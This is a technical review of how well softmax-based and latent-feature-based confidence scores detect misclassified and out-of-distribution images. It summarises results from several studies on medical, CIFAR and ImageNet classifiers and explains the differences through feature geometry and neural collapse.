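| (2.5, 2) | correct | 10 | 0.99995 | 3 | 4.25 | 5 |
| (1, 0.5) | correct | 4 | 0.98 | 5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| (0.3, 0) | wrong | 1.2 | 0.77 | 7 | 2.89 | 4 |
| (0.5, 0) | wrong | 2 | 0.88 | 6 | 2.25 | 3 |
| (3, 4) | OOD | 12 | 0.999994 | 1 | 17 | 7 |
| (2.8, −4) | OOD | 11.2 | 0.99999 | 2 | 16.64 | 6 |

With three correct inputs, two errors and two OOD inputs, each task has six pairs if OOD detection uses only the correct ID inputs.

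| Score | AUROC_f | AUROC_OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 6/6 = 1.00 | 0/6 = 0.00 |
| Mahalanobis | 4/6 = 0.67 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

The dog at (2.5, 2) causes both of the Mahalanobis score's mistakes. It is farther from the dog mean than either misclassified cat, but mostly along v, which is irrelevant to the label. The airplanes cause all of MSP's mistakes. They are far from every class, but they have larger u than any dog, so the classifier is more confident about them. Both values of AUROC_OOD would stay the same if the ID group included the two misclassified cats.

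Entropy, the logit margin, the maximum logit and energy would all rank the seven inputs as MSP does, because each depends only on u here and increases with it. A different latent-space score can avoid the reversal, so the ranking depends more on what a score measures than on whether it uses features or logits. One such score is a simplified Trust Score, which divides the distance to the cat mean by the distance to the dog mean. It is at least 2.39 for the three correct inputs and at most 1.67 for the other four, so its AUROC is 1.00 on both tasks.

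We chose these seven inputs as an extreme case in which the scores disagree. If we draw many cats and dogs at random from the two Gaussians, AUROC_f is about 0.96 for MSP and 0.8 for the Mahalanobis score. No score could do better than 0.96, because MSP equals r(x) in this example. If the OOD inputs are spread evenly over a square from −10 to 10 in both directions, AUROC_OOD is about 0.20 for MSP and 0.97 for Mahalanobis, so the order of the two scores still reverses, but less completely than with the seven inputs.

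In one respect, the example overstates how well the Mahalanobis score detects errors. Real networks have hundreds of features, and variation in those that don't help separate the classes can obscure the small extra distance of a misclassified input. With 510 more features like v, the squared distances of correctly classified inputs would average about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. Misclassified inputs would average only about 2 higher, so the Mahalanobis score's AUROC_f would fall to about 0.52, while MSP's would stay at 0.96. In a trained network the class means may be much farther apart than in this example, but the extra features still add noise to the distance.

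### When the two kinds agree

The two kinds of score can agree on OOD inputs that lie between classes. In their analysis of LogitGap, Liang, Hou and colleagues model an OOD feature vector as a weighted average of features from two ID classes, plus noise. The top two logits are then closer together than for a typical ID input, so MSP falls. Latent-space distance also increases, but it flags the input clearly only if the classes are far enough apart. An input halfway between two class means that are 4 standard deviations apart has a squared distance of 4 from each. If the means are 20 standard deviations apart, the squared distance is 100, which would stand out even with 512 features.

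In *Are All Outliers Alike?*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) give examples of this limitation. They trained a network on two classes shaped like half-moons and tested it on three clusters of OOD points. MSP missed the cluster far from all the training data. A latent-space score that measured how poorly an input fits each class's main directions of variation missed the cluster between the classes. On a CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis score also missed an OOD image whose features appeared to lie between those of cats and frogs.

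OOD inputs that fall between classes are hard to distinguish from misclassified in-distribution (ID) inputs. In the experiments in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024), the failures of every OOD detector tested were concentrated on misclassified ID images.

The two kinds of score also agree on errors if the misclassified inputs are unusual. Suppose a cat in a strange pose has features (0.3, 4) and the classifier labels it "dog". Its MSP is 0.77 and its squared distance is 18.9, so both scores rank it below all three correctly classified dogs.

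An experiment by Begon and Geurts suggests that many misclassified images are not unusual in this way. Batch normalization layers standardize each channel of activations using a mean and variance stored during training, and their score counts how many channels have an abnormal variance for a given image. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50, the score had an AUROC of 96.0% for detecting house numbers but 49.1% for detecting errors, and two other network designs gave similar results. Begon and Geurts conclude that the networks' mistakes do not generally come from statistical outliers.

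## Which kind of score does better when both tasks are run on the same classifier?

In most studies that ran both tasks, MSP and similar output-based scores detected misclassifications better than latent-space distances did. A few latent-space scores have detected them better than MSP, mainly on small datasets or on images altered to fool the network. Results for OOD detection vary more. The Mahalanobis score beat MSP by more than 20 points in one study, but matched it or did worse in others.

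### Medical images with rulers and annotations

In 2024, Anthony and Kamnitsas compared 16 scores on skin photographs and breast ultrasound images. They trained ResNet18 and VGG16 five times each, from different random starts, on images without artifacts. The ID test sets held about 140 skin images and 55 breast images without artifacts. The OOD sets held 250 skin images with rulers and 228 breast images with annotations. A ruler does not change the diagnosis, so the network can still classify an OOD image correctly. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

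| Images and network | AUROC_OOD, MSP | AUROC_OOD, Mahalanobis | AUROC_f, MSP | AUROC_f, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 49.3 | 76.9 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 51.9 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 66.3 | 52.7 |
| Breast, VGG16 | 52.4 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 52.2 |

In every row, the Mahalanobis score was better at OOD detection, by 20 to 28 points, and MSP was better at finding errors, by 2 to 14 points. With test sets this small, the two-point gap on skin images with ResNet18 could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gaps on breast images, where the Mahalanobis score ranked errors barely better than a random score would.

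The Mahalanobis score's large lead in OOD detection depends partly on knowing what kind of change to expect, because Anthony and Kamnitsas computed the score from an early layer chosen for detecting rulers and annotations.

No score was good at finding errors. The highest AUROC_f in the comparison was 70.9%, achieved by DICE, an output-based score that computes the logits from only the most influential weights of the last layer. On skin images with ResNet18, DICE beat MSP on both tasks, with an AUROC_OOD of 68.5% and an AUROC_f of 67.8%. But the researchers tuned DICE's settings on OOD images, and on skin images with VGG16 its AUROC_f was three points below MSP's.

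### How an artifact can raise confidence

MSP can detect a ruler only if the ruler makes the network less confident. To test whether it does, Anthony and Kamnitsas edited all 478 OOD images by hand, covering each artifact with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothing the edges. They did not use a generative model because it might have added a new artifact or changed the correct diagnosis. They then ran the network on both versions of each image to estimate how the artifact had affected the output.

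Some artifacts raised the network's confidence to levels typical of in-distribution images. In one example, the network gave the correct diagnosis only when a ruler was present, and in another it was wrong only when a ruler was present. The ruler's markings may resemble a pattern of light and dark associated with one diagnosis in the training data, which would push the network's prediction toward that diagnosis. ReLU networks also tend to be confident far from their training data, which may contribute.

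The researchers then set a threshold for each score and examined the predictions above it. With MSP, the accepted predictions were more accurate than the full set, but the proportion of OOD images hardly fell. Among the accepted OOD images, the share that the network got right only because of the artifact rose. AUROC_f counts these predictions as successes, although they could fail at a hospital where rulers are not linked to the same diagnosis. The Mahalanobis score removed more OOD images, but the remaining predictions could be less accurate than the original set.

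### Two hundred ImageNet classes and nine OOD sets

Xia and Bouganis ran a larger comparison in 2022, using ordinary photographs and new-class shift. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes five times, each from a different random start, and its average error rate was 19%. Their nine OOD sets ranged from similar ImageNet classes to colonoscopy video frames and random noise. The table gives AUROCs in percent, and in both columns the group that should score high contains only correctly classified ID images.

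| Score | Against ID errors | Against OOD images (mean of nine sets) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.41 | 91.00 |
| Negative entropy | 90.07 | 91.81 |
| Energy | 82.05 | 92.06 |
| ViM | 80.62 | 92.34 |
| Feature norm (sum of absolute values) | 48.06 | 78.22 |
| Residual | 47.59 | 58.45 |

The feature norm and the residual are the only scores in the table that don't use the logits. Both were slightly worse than chance at finding errors, which Xia and Bouganis had expected because neither score depends on the last layer. They also did much worse than MSP on OOD images, so using latent features does not guarantee good OOD detection.

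ViM, which adds energy to the residual, had the highest mean for OOD images, but it beat MSP on only four of the nine sets. Its largest gain over MSP was on random noise, where it scored 99.8% against 89.3%. On the similar ImageNet classes, it scored 78.9% against MSP's 85.6%. A different selection of OOD sets could easily have given MSP the highest mean.

ViM made a small average gain but did almost ten points worse at detecting errors. Energy shows a similar pattern, even though it is an output-based score. Negative entropy gained 0.8 points on OOD images and lost only 0.3 on errors.

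### Gaining on one task by losing on the other

A new score can improve on MSP at OOD detection by giving OOD inputs lower scores. It can also improve by giving misclassified ID inputs higher scores, since the ID group usually includes them, but this makes errors harder to detect.

Suppose two correctly classified images score 0.9 and 0.7, a misclassified one scores 0.4, and an OOD image scores 0.5. AUROC_f is 1, and AUROC_OOD over all three ID images is 2/3. If a new score changes only the misclassified image, raising it to 0.8, AUROC_f falls to 1/2. AUROC_OOD rises to 1, although the new score is no better at separating the OOD image from the correctly classified ones.

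Energy's advantage over MSP on iNaturalist photographs disappears when misclassified ID images are left out of the comparison. Against correctly classified images alone, Xia and Bouganis measured 94.1% for energy and 94.2% for MSP. On other OOD sets, leaving out the misclassified images removes only part of the advantage. On microscope images of colorectal tissue, energy still reached 99.1%, against 94.9% for MSP.

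The same effect lowers MSP's AUROC_OOD, because MSP gives low scores to ambiguous ID images. Li and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, in which the classifier gives OOD images a clear label. In their experiments, output-based scores could not separate ID images from photographs of striped textures.

### How many errors ViM can afford

A system that rejects both errors and OOD inputs has to weigh ViM's small gain against its larger loss. Let e be the share of ID errors among all the inputs that the system should reject. The pooled AUROC is the average of the two columns in the table, weighted by e and 1 − e, so ViM's advantage over MSP in percentage points is

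(1 − e)(92.34 − 91.00) − e(90.41 − 80.62) = 1.34 − 11.13e

This is positive only if e is below about 12%. The network misclassifies 19% of ID images, so 1,000 ID images produce about 190 errors. For these to make up less than 12% of the inputs to reject, the system would have to receive about 1,400 OOD images for every 1,000 ID images. Few classifiers are used where most inputs are OOD.

Energy has a similar limit of 11%. Negative entropy beats MSP as long as errors make up less than 70% of the inputs to reject, which requires only about 80 OOD images per 1,000 ID images. These limits are based on the average over the nine OOD sets, with every wrong acceptance weighted equally, so they are only a rough guide for any particular system.

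Xia and Bouganis took their 200 classes from *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They say that paper had already shown that some methods designed for OOD detection do poorly when they must also detect misclassifications.

### Softmax baselines under many kinds of shift

Jaeger and colleagues covered a wider range of conditions in their 2022 study. Their six datasets included tissue slides from several hospitals, photographs from wildlife cameras, house numbers and both CIFAR datasets. They tested ordinary ID images, images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. They ran most scores on both convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, but they ran the Mahalanobis score only on the transformer.

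No score had a better AURC than MSP across the whole range of tests. MSP, or its average over Monte Carlo dropout runs, was best or close to best on all ID test sets and under every shift except new classes. Three methods that learn a confidence score during training did not keep their published advantage on more complex datasets or under covariate shift.

The study's appendix also reports AUROC_f. The table shows selected transformer results in percent. The rows for new classes compare OOD images with only the correctly classified ID images.

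| Training data | Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | ID | 98.1 | 97.3 | 77.9 |
| Wildlife cameras | ID | 86.5 | 81.2 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ID | 90.3 | 84.5 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ID | 94.9 | 92.8 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-100, grouped into broad classes | unfamiliar subtypes | 81.8 | 76.9 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | corrupted images | 92.8 | 91.9 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | new classes: TinyImageNet | 89.7 | 91.2 | 94.7 |
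| CIFAR-10 | new classes: CIFAR-100 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| House numbers | new classes: unseen digits | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.3 |
| Wildlife cameras | new classes: unseen species | 86.1 | 86.5 | 71.3 |

The Mahalanobis score had a lower AUROC than MSP for detecting errors on all six ID test sets, by 4 to 20 points. It was also worse under every kind of covariate shift. With unfamiliar subtypes of the CIFAR-100 classes, its AUROC fell to 57.6%, 24 points below MSP's. It beat MSP on most of the tests with new classes, but was 15 points behind when the new classes were in wildlife photographs. ImageNet pretraining may have given the transformer poor features for wildlife photographs, since this was the only dataset on which a convolutional network did better overall.

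The maximum logit follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. It was worse than MSP on every ID test set and slightly better in all four rows with new classes.

These comparisons did not use exactly the same classifier for every score. Jaeger and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer separately for different scores, choosing the learning rate and whether to use dropout to get the best AURC for each. The resulting classifiers had almost the same accuracy, except on wildlife photographs, where the classifier for MSP reached 72.8% and the one for the Mahalanobis score 70.9%. That difference seems too small to explain a 19-point gap in AUROC_f, but the fine-tuning may also have changed the features.

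The study also tested two scores computed from repeated runs with Monte Carlo dropout. Expected entropy is the average entropy of the runs' predictions and is often taken to reflect ambiguous labels. Mutual information measures how much the runs disagree and is often taken to reflect unfamiliar inputs. Expected entropy generally did better on in-distribution images, as the theory predicts, but mutual information did not do better under distribution shift. Choosing a score by the kind of uncertainty it is supposed to measure would therefore have been unreliable.

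### Later evidence on output-based scores

Later studies mostly agree that progress in OOD detection does not carry over to misclassification detection. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested popular OOD detection methods, including changes to training and post-hoc scores such as ODIN, energy and the maximum logit, and found that many made misclassification detection worse. They observed that OOD methods tend to lower the confidence of correctly classified ID images, bringing it closer to that of misclassified ones. They attribute the conflict to a difference between the optimal rules for rejecting errors and OOD inputs.

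Zhu and colleagues also developed a training method that helps with both tasks. It looks for flat minima, settings of the network's weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. Correct predictions at such a minimum tend to survive small changes to the weights, so the researchers expected them to keep a larger margin over errors. The method improved misclassification detection and also did well on standard OOD tests. The conflict between the tasks can therefore change with training, even when the dataset and network design stay the same. But the method can't help a post-hoc score on a classifier that has already been trained.

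*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), a paper on classifiers that combine several kinds of input, repeats the conclusion that methods optimized for OOD detection are generally suboptimal for finding errors. It relies on earlier studies for this, including the work on flat minima, so it adds little independent evidence.

In measurements from October 2026, Kalita and Singh froze the features of four convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer for each of four datasets. The average AUROC_f was 87.6% for MSP, 87.4% for the logit margin, 80.4% for the maximum logit and 78.4% for energy. On photographs of scenes, the gap between MSP and energy grew to 21 points. They attribute energy's lower scores to the short training of the last layer, which left the scale of the logits uncalibrated, so the gap may be smaller in fully trained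 networks.

The OOD detection results come from 14 networks trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10. With house numbers as the OOD set, MSP had an AUROC_OOD of 89.0%, and energy and the Mahalanobis score both had 88.9%. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, MSP and energy had 85.3% and the Mahalanobis score had 80.1%. The Mahalanobis score had no advantage even on house numbers, which are far OOD, although it had a large lead on rulers and annotations.

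Kalita and Singh found a score that beat MSP at detecting errors on the same 14 networks. The score is the highest class probability after averaging the network's predictions over flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image. Its AUROC_f was 93.9%, compared with 92.0% for MSP. It requires extra passes through the network but no latent features. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging gives a better estimate of the class probabilities, which the ideal score for errors also requires.

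Output-based scores can also improve by taking into account which classes the network tends to confuse. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, define an uncertainty score called Rel-U:

Rel-U = Σ_i Σ_j d_ij p_i p_j

Each weight d_ij measures how strongly a split of probability between classes i and j suggests an error. The researchers learn the weights from examples of correct and wrong predictions. If a network often confuses cats with dogs, an equal split between cat and dog can count as more uncertain than an equal split between cat and truck. MSP and entropy would treat the two alike. If d_ij is 1 for every pair of different classes, the formula reduces to 1 − Σ_k p_k², the basis of an earlier score called Doctor.

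For a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions also accepted 32.7% of the errors with MSP, 21.5% with Doctor and 18.3% with Rel-U. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 45.1% with MSP and 41.5% with both Doctor and Rel-U. The three methods had similar AUROCs, so the advantage of Doctor and Rel-U lies mainly in how they rank predictions near this threshold. The researchers also tuned settings for Doctor and Rel-U on part of the test data, while plain MSP had no settings to tune.

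*RAT* (2025) instead scores an image by its distance from the decision boundary. This distance, called the robust radius, is the size of the smallest change to the input that would alter the predicted class. Misclassified images tend to have a much smaller radius than correctly classified ones, and the score was competitive on several benchmarks. It measures distance in the input space, not the latent space, and does not measure how familiar the image is.

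### Latent-space scores that found more errors

Trust Score is the best-known latent-space score that outperforms the classifier's own confidence at finding errors, though mainly on small datasets. In their 2018 experiments, Jiang and colleagues measured precision instead of AUROC, using the share of the highest-scoring predictions that were correct and the share of the lowest-scoring predictions that were wrong. Features from later layers of a network generally worked better than those from earlier layers.

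The theory behind Trust Score may explain why it helps less on larger image datasets. The score relies on an estimate of the region where each class is dense. One term in the bound on the estimation error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of training examples in the class and D is the number of features. With 5,000 examples, this factor is 0.43 for five features but 0.99 for 512, so thousands of examples hardly improve the guarantee. If the features lie near a surface with fewer dimensions, the bound depends on that smaller number instead, so Trust Score can still work with many features. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) also argues that local distances mean less in high dimensions.

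*Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) tested Trust Score, MSP and its own score, introspection, on both tasks. All three were about equally good at finding errors. But on images of random noise in one experiment, Trust Score and MSP had a false positive rate of 100%, while introspection had 0%. Trust Score can miss inputs that are far from all the training data because it discards absolute distances.

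Nearby training examples can still add information that the softmax probabilities lack. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) uses the classifier's output and the input's neighbors to train a function that predicts whether the classifier's label is right. This combined score did better than Trust Score and than versions that used only the output or only the neighbors. The neighbors-only version also did better than Trust Score, which suggests that Trust Score's fixed ratio of distances misses some of the information in the neighborhood. Unlike Trust Score, the learned function must be trained on examples of right and wrong predictions.

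Latent-space scores show their clearest advantage on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to make the network misclassify them. Kalita and Singh changed each pixel of CIFAR-10 images by at most 4/255 of its range and measured how well each score ranked the original images above the altered ones. The AUROC was 80.0% for the Mahalanobis score and 10.5% for MSP. In a similar test on four of the networks, the attack changed 98% of the predictions, so detecting an altered image was nearly the same as detecting an error. MSP fell far below 50% because the network's wrong answers on the altered images had higher confidence than its answers on the originals.

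Which score does better depends on the attack. In the 2019 tests of introspection, MSP had an AUROC of 14.4% against the BIM attack in one experiment, compared with 56.1% for Trust Score. Against DeepFool, MSP was the best of the three scores on CIFAR-10. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label, so the altered images stay close to the decision boundary, and their average MSP was only 54%. An attacker who knows which score the system uses can also try to fool that score. The attacks by Kalita and Singh that the Mahalanobis score detected were not designed to do this.

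## Why does the best out-of-distribution score change with the network and the data?

The Mahalanobis score beat MSP by more than 20 points on medical images with rulers and annotations, but did not beat it on some ordinary photographs. Part of this difference comes from the OOD images. The network also matters, because a latent-space score depends on how training arranged the features.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 20 scores to study how the best one depends on the network and the training data, in work first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026. They used VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. They trained each network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broad ones, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They ranked the scores by AURC and a related measure,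 AUGRC, so their rankings could differ from AUROC rankings.

### Grouping scores that are statistically tied

With 20 scores, the one with the best average may owe its place to chance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore look for a group of winners:

1. Rank all the scores within each comparison, such as one OOD set with one training set and one training method.
2. Average each score's ranks and use the Friedman test to check whether the averages differ by more than chance would allow.
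3. If they do, test every pair of scores, with a correction for the number of pairs.
4. Find the largest groups in which no two scores differ significantly. The top group is one that contains the score with the best average rank.

Suppose three scores have average ranks of 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6 over ten comparisons. The first and third differ significantly in the pairwise test, but the second does not differ significantly from either. The first and second scores form the top group, and the second also forms another group with the third.

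Two scores in the top group may still differ in quality. With few comparisons, the test misses real differences, so the groups get larger. Each CIFAR training set has only two near and two far OOD sets, so some of the ties may be due to too little data.

The comparisons also do not always use the same classifier for every score. For each score, the researchers used networks trained either with or without dropout, whichever gave the better AUGRC on validation data. On CIFAR-10, for example, they computed the energy score from VGG-13 networks trained with dropout and a cosine score from networks trained without it. Some differences between scores may therefore come from the networks.

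### The ranking on two networks

The table shows which scores appeared most often in the top groups.

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ID errors | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
| Near OOD | energy, maximum logit | no consistent winner |
| Mid OOD | cosine, fDBD, energy | kernel reconstruction error |
| Far OOD | cosine, fDBD, NNGuide | residual, ViM, pNML |

The cosine score is the cosine between h and the closest class's weight vector. Reconstruction error, like the residual score, measures how far h lies from the main directions of the training features. The kernel version does this after a nonlinear transformation. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to nearby training features. The pNML score estimates how easily refitting the last layer to the input could make the network accept any label.

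Softmax-based scores were best at detecting misclassifications on both networks, as in the earlier studies. For OOD detection, the best score depended on the network. On VGG-13, logit-based scores did best when the OOD images were most like the training data, but scores based on angles and decision boundaries overtook them as the images became less similar. On the transformer, the best scores for mid and far OOD images measured how poorly the features fit the main directions of the training data.

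The VGG-13 pattern is an average over training sets. With CIFAR-10, energy was in the top group at every distance. With CIFAR-100, the cosine score, NNGuide and fDBD led on mid OOD images, but only fDBD remained in the top group on far ones.

### Neural collapse

To explain these differences, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how close each network was to neural collapse. This is a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears in the last-layer features of classifiers that have trained for a long time, and it has three parts:

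- The training features of each class shrink toward their class mean, until the class is almost a single point.
- The class means become equally long, measured from the overall mean, and spread out evenly at the widest possible angle.
- The last layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.

With three classes, the means point in directions 120° apart. With C classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/(C − 1), which gives an angle of about 96° for ten classes. The cosine cannot be lower for all pairs at once. If C unit vectors have a common cosine β, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)β. This cannot be negative, so β is at least −1/(C − 1).

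Real networks approach this arrangement to different degrees. The table gives two of the study's eight measurements. The first compares the spread within classes with the spread between them. The second is 0 when the weight vectors and class means line up perfectly and 2 when they are unrelated.

| Training set | Spread, VGG-13 | Spread, transformer | Misalignment, VGG-13 | Misalignment, transformer |
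|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.002 | 0.037 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The networks differ most in how well their weights align with the means. On CIFAR-10, the overall cosine between the two is 0.98 for VGG-13 and 0.37 for the transformer.

### What collapse does to each kind of score

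Suppose a network has collapsed completely, the overall mean is at the origin and the biases are zero. Every class mean has length R, and each weight vector is α times its class mean. A training image of class k then has features μ_k, and its logits are

z_k = αR², and z_j = −αR²/(C − 1) for every other class j

All training images therefore have the same maximum logit and energy, whatever their class. This helps logit-based scores, because one threshold suits every class. The training images also all have a cosine score of exactly 1, and any input whose features point in another direction scores lower.

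An OOD input whose features have length r and make an angle θ with the closest class mean has a maximum logit of αRr cos θ. If θ is 45°, the maximum logit is 0.71αR² when r equals R, but 1.06αR² when r is 1.5R, which is higher than the maximum logit of training images. The cosine score is 0.71 in both cases.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier think this is why energy and the maximum logit lose their lead on far OOD images, which may have unusually long feature vectors. They infer this from the change in ranking and don't support it with measured norms. In other networks, OOD features are often shorter than ID features, which would help the logit-based scores.

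The Mahalanobis score has a different problem under collapse. The covariance matrix S shrinks along with the spread within classes, and if it shrinks unevenly, directions with almost no variance can dominate the distance. The ranking stays the same if S shrinks by the same factor in every direction.

If the last-layer features of test images collapsed completely, a misclassified image would have exactly the same features as correctly classified images of the predicted class, so no score based on those features could detect the error. Test features never collapse this far, and scores for detecting errors rely on the variation that remains.

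The researchers attribute fDBD's success for CIFAR-100 on VGG-13 to the weaker alignment between weights and means. fDBD measures distance to the decision boundaries, which depend on the weights, so it does not need features to point along a weight vector. The researchers also cite a lack of shrinkage within the classes, but their measurements don't support this, since the spread is no larger for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10.

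The transformer's weak alignment may come from pretraining. If a network learned separate directions for dogs, foxes, wolves and coyotes during pretraining, fine-tuning it on a dataset with only dogs may widen the "dog" region to include all four. A fox would then get a high logit for "dog", but its features might still fit the dog training data poorly, which a reconstruction or residual score could detect. The researchers consider this explanation likely but did not test it directly.

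To test the effect of changing the features, they replaced h with a version rebuilt from only the main directions of the training data and recomputed the scores. On VGG-13, this improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, though not by enough to put it in a top group. For the cosine score, fDBD and NNGuide, it helped in 70 to 80% of comparisons. The best way to rebuild the features also depended on the network. Using separate directions for each predicted class made the cosine score worse on VGG-13 but gave some of the largest gains on the transformer.

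### How well collapse predicts the ranking

If collapse determines which scores do well, the scores should rank similarly on networks with similar collapse measurements. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier computed two distances for every pair of model configurations, one between their collapse measurements and one between their score rankings. They correlated the two sets of distances and compared the result with the correlations from 9,999 random shufflings.

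The correlation was 0.64 for VGG-13 with ordinary cross-entropy training, 0.68 and 0.31 for two other training methods, and 0.59 for the transformer. All four were statistically significant (p ≤ 0.004).

These correlations do not prove that collapse causes the change in ranking. In three of the four cases, the most predictive measurement was how far the angles between weight vectors are from the widest possible. On VGG-13, this measurement was 0.25 with 10 classes, 0.14 with 20 and 0.07 with 100 or 200. On the transformer, it fell from 0.29 to 0.04. The measurement may partly reflect the number of classes, which could affect the ranking in other ways.

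In a more practical test, the researchers checked whether the measurements can identify good scores for a new network. For each score, they trained a logistic regression on VGG-13 to predict whether that score would be in the top group. The inputs were the eight collapse measurements, the training set and whether the OOD images were near, mid or far. They then applied the regressions to ResNet-18, another convolutional network, without retraining them or using any OOD images from the new network.

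The study measured the result by regret, which is the AUGRC of the best score on the predicted shortlist minus the AUGRC of the best score available. Regret is zero when the shortlist includes the best score. The table compares the shortlist with always using the strongest single score, which was the cosine score when all scores were considered together.

| Scores allowed | OOD group | Regret of shortlist | Regret of fixed score |
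|---|---|---|---|
| All | near | 1.02 | 2.07 |
| All | mid | 1.18 | 3.52 |
| All | far | 0.39 | 2.40 |
| Output-based only | near | 1.42 | 3.49 |
| Output-based only | far | 4.99 | 3.77 |
| Latent-space only | mid | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Latent-space only | far | 0.75 | 2.19 |

The shortlist did worse than a fixed score in one case, when the choice was limited to output-based scores on far OOD images. With VGG-13, latent-space scores tended to do better on these images, so a method trained on VGG-13's top groups had few high-ranking output-based scores to learn from.

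However, the comparison favors the shortlist. With all scores allowed, the shortlist contained between 4.2 and 6.5 scores on average, and its regret counts only the best of them, while the fixed choice is a single score. An engineer without OOD images would not know which shortlisted score was best. The measurements do seem to reduce the number of scores worth considering, but picking one score from the shortlist would give a higher regret than the table shows.

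The test also used the same four training sets for both networks, and ResNet-18 is fairly similar to VGG-13. The researchers did not test whether the method carries over from a convolutional network to a transformer.

### Why the Mahalanobis score failed on some ImageNet networks

On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score is among the best OOD scores for some networks and among the worst for others of similar accuracy. Müller and Hein trace much of this inconsistency to the feature norm.

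The score assumes that classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance. In high dimensions, this implies that feature norms vary little within a class. The expected value of ‖h‖² is the sum of the variances plus ‖μ_c‖², and ‖h‖² varies little relative to that value. For 1,024 independent features with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the norm averages about 32 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

The feature norms of SwinV2, a vision transformer, varied far more than this, both within and between classes. A shared covariance misrepresents many classes in that case. Suppose class A has short feature vectors with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and an equally common class B has longer ones with a standard deviation of 4. The shared variance is (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. An input three standard deviations from the mean of class A adds 9/8.5 = 1.1 to the squared distance, while an ordinary input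 one standard deviation from the mean of class B adds 16/8.5 = 1.9, so the unusual input seems closer to the training data.

Müller and Hein also multiplied the features of OOD images by a constant, which changed the features' length but not their direction. Lengthening the features improved detection, and shortening them worsened it.

Mahalanobis++ scales features to unit length, which largely removes the dependence on their norm. It also spreads false alarms, meaning rejected ID images, over more classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, they came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes before scaling and 728 after. If the covariance suited every class equally well, nearly all classes would be represented.

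The main results cover 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD sets. They measure the share of OOD images accepted by a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. Differences in AUROC can be larger or smaller than differences in this measure.

| Score | Average over five OOD sets | NINCO only |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 58.6% |
| k-NN | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 54.9% |
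| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 38.9% | 43.2% |

NINCO is a set of images from which its creators removed anything that belongs to an ImageNet class. Most of the other OOD sets contain some ID images by mistake, and these count as errors when a score correctly accepts them.

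Scaling improved the Mahalanobis score on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the exceptions were vision transformers trained with augreg, a selected combination of data augmentation and regularization. Their feature norms already closely matched the Gaussian model's predictions, so scaling had little to correct and discarded information that may have been useful.

Scaling also fixed a failure on artificial images. Before scaling, the Mahalanobis score accepted more than 10% of the images for 10 of 17 kinds of simple synthetic image on SwinV2, and for 14 of the 17 on a transformer pretrained with CLIP. After scaling, no kind exceeded 10% on either network.

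### The same architecture with different training

Müller and Hein tested several versions of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. The networks in the table have the same architecture but different training. The percentages are again the share of OOD images accepted, averaged over the five OOD sets.

| Training recipe | Accuracy | Energy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
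| augreg | 84.5% | 33.7% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| original | 81.8% | 30.7% | 30.9% | 27.5% |
| miil | 84.3% | 35.0% | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| augreg2 | 85.1% | 45.9% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| CLIP, then fine-tuning | 86.2% | 37.7% | 43.2% | 28.1% |

The Mahalanobis score beats energy by 8 points with the augreg recipe but loses to it by 12 with the miil recipe. Results from either network alone would be misleading about vision transformers in general. When the features are scaled to unit length, the Mahalanobis score beats energy in every row.

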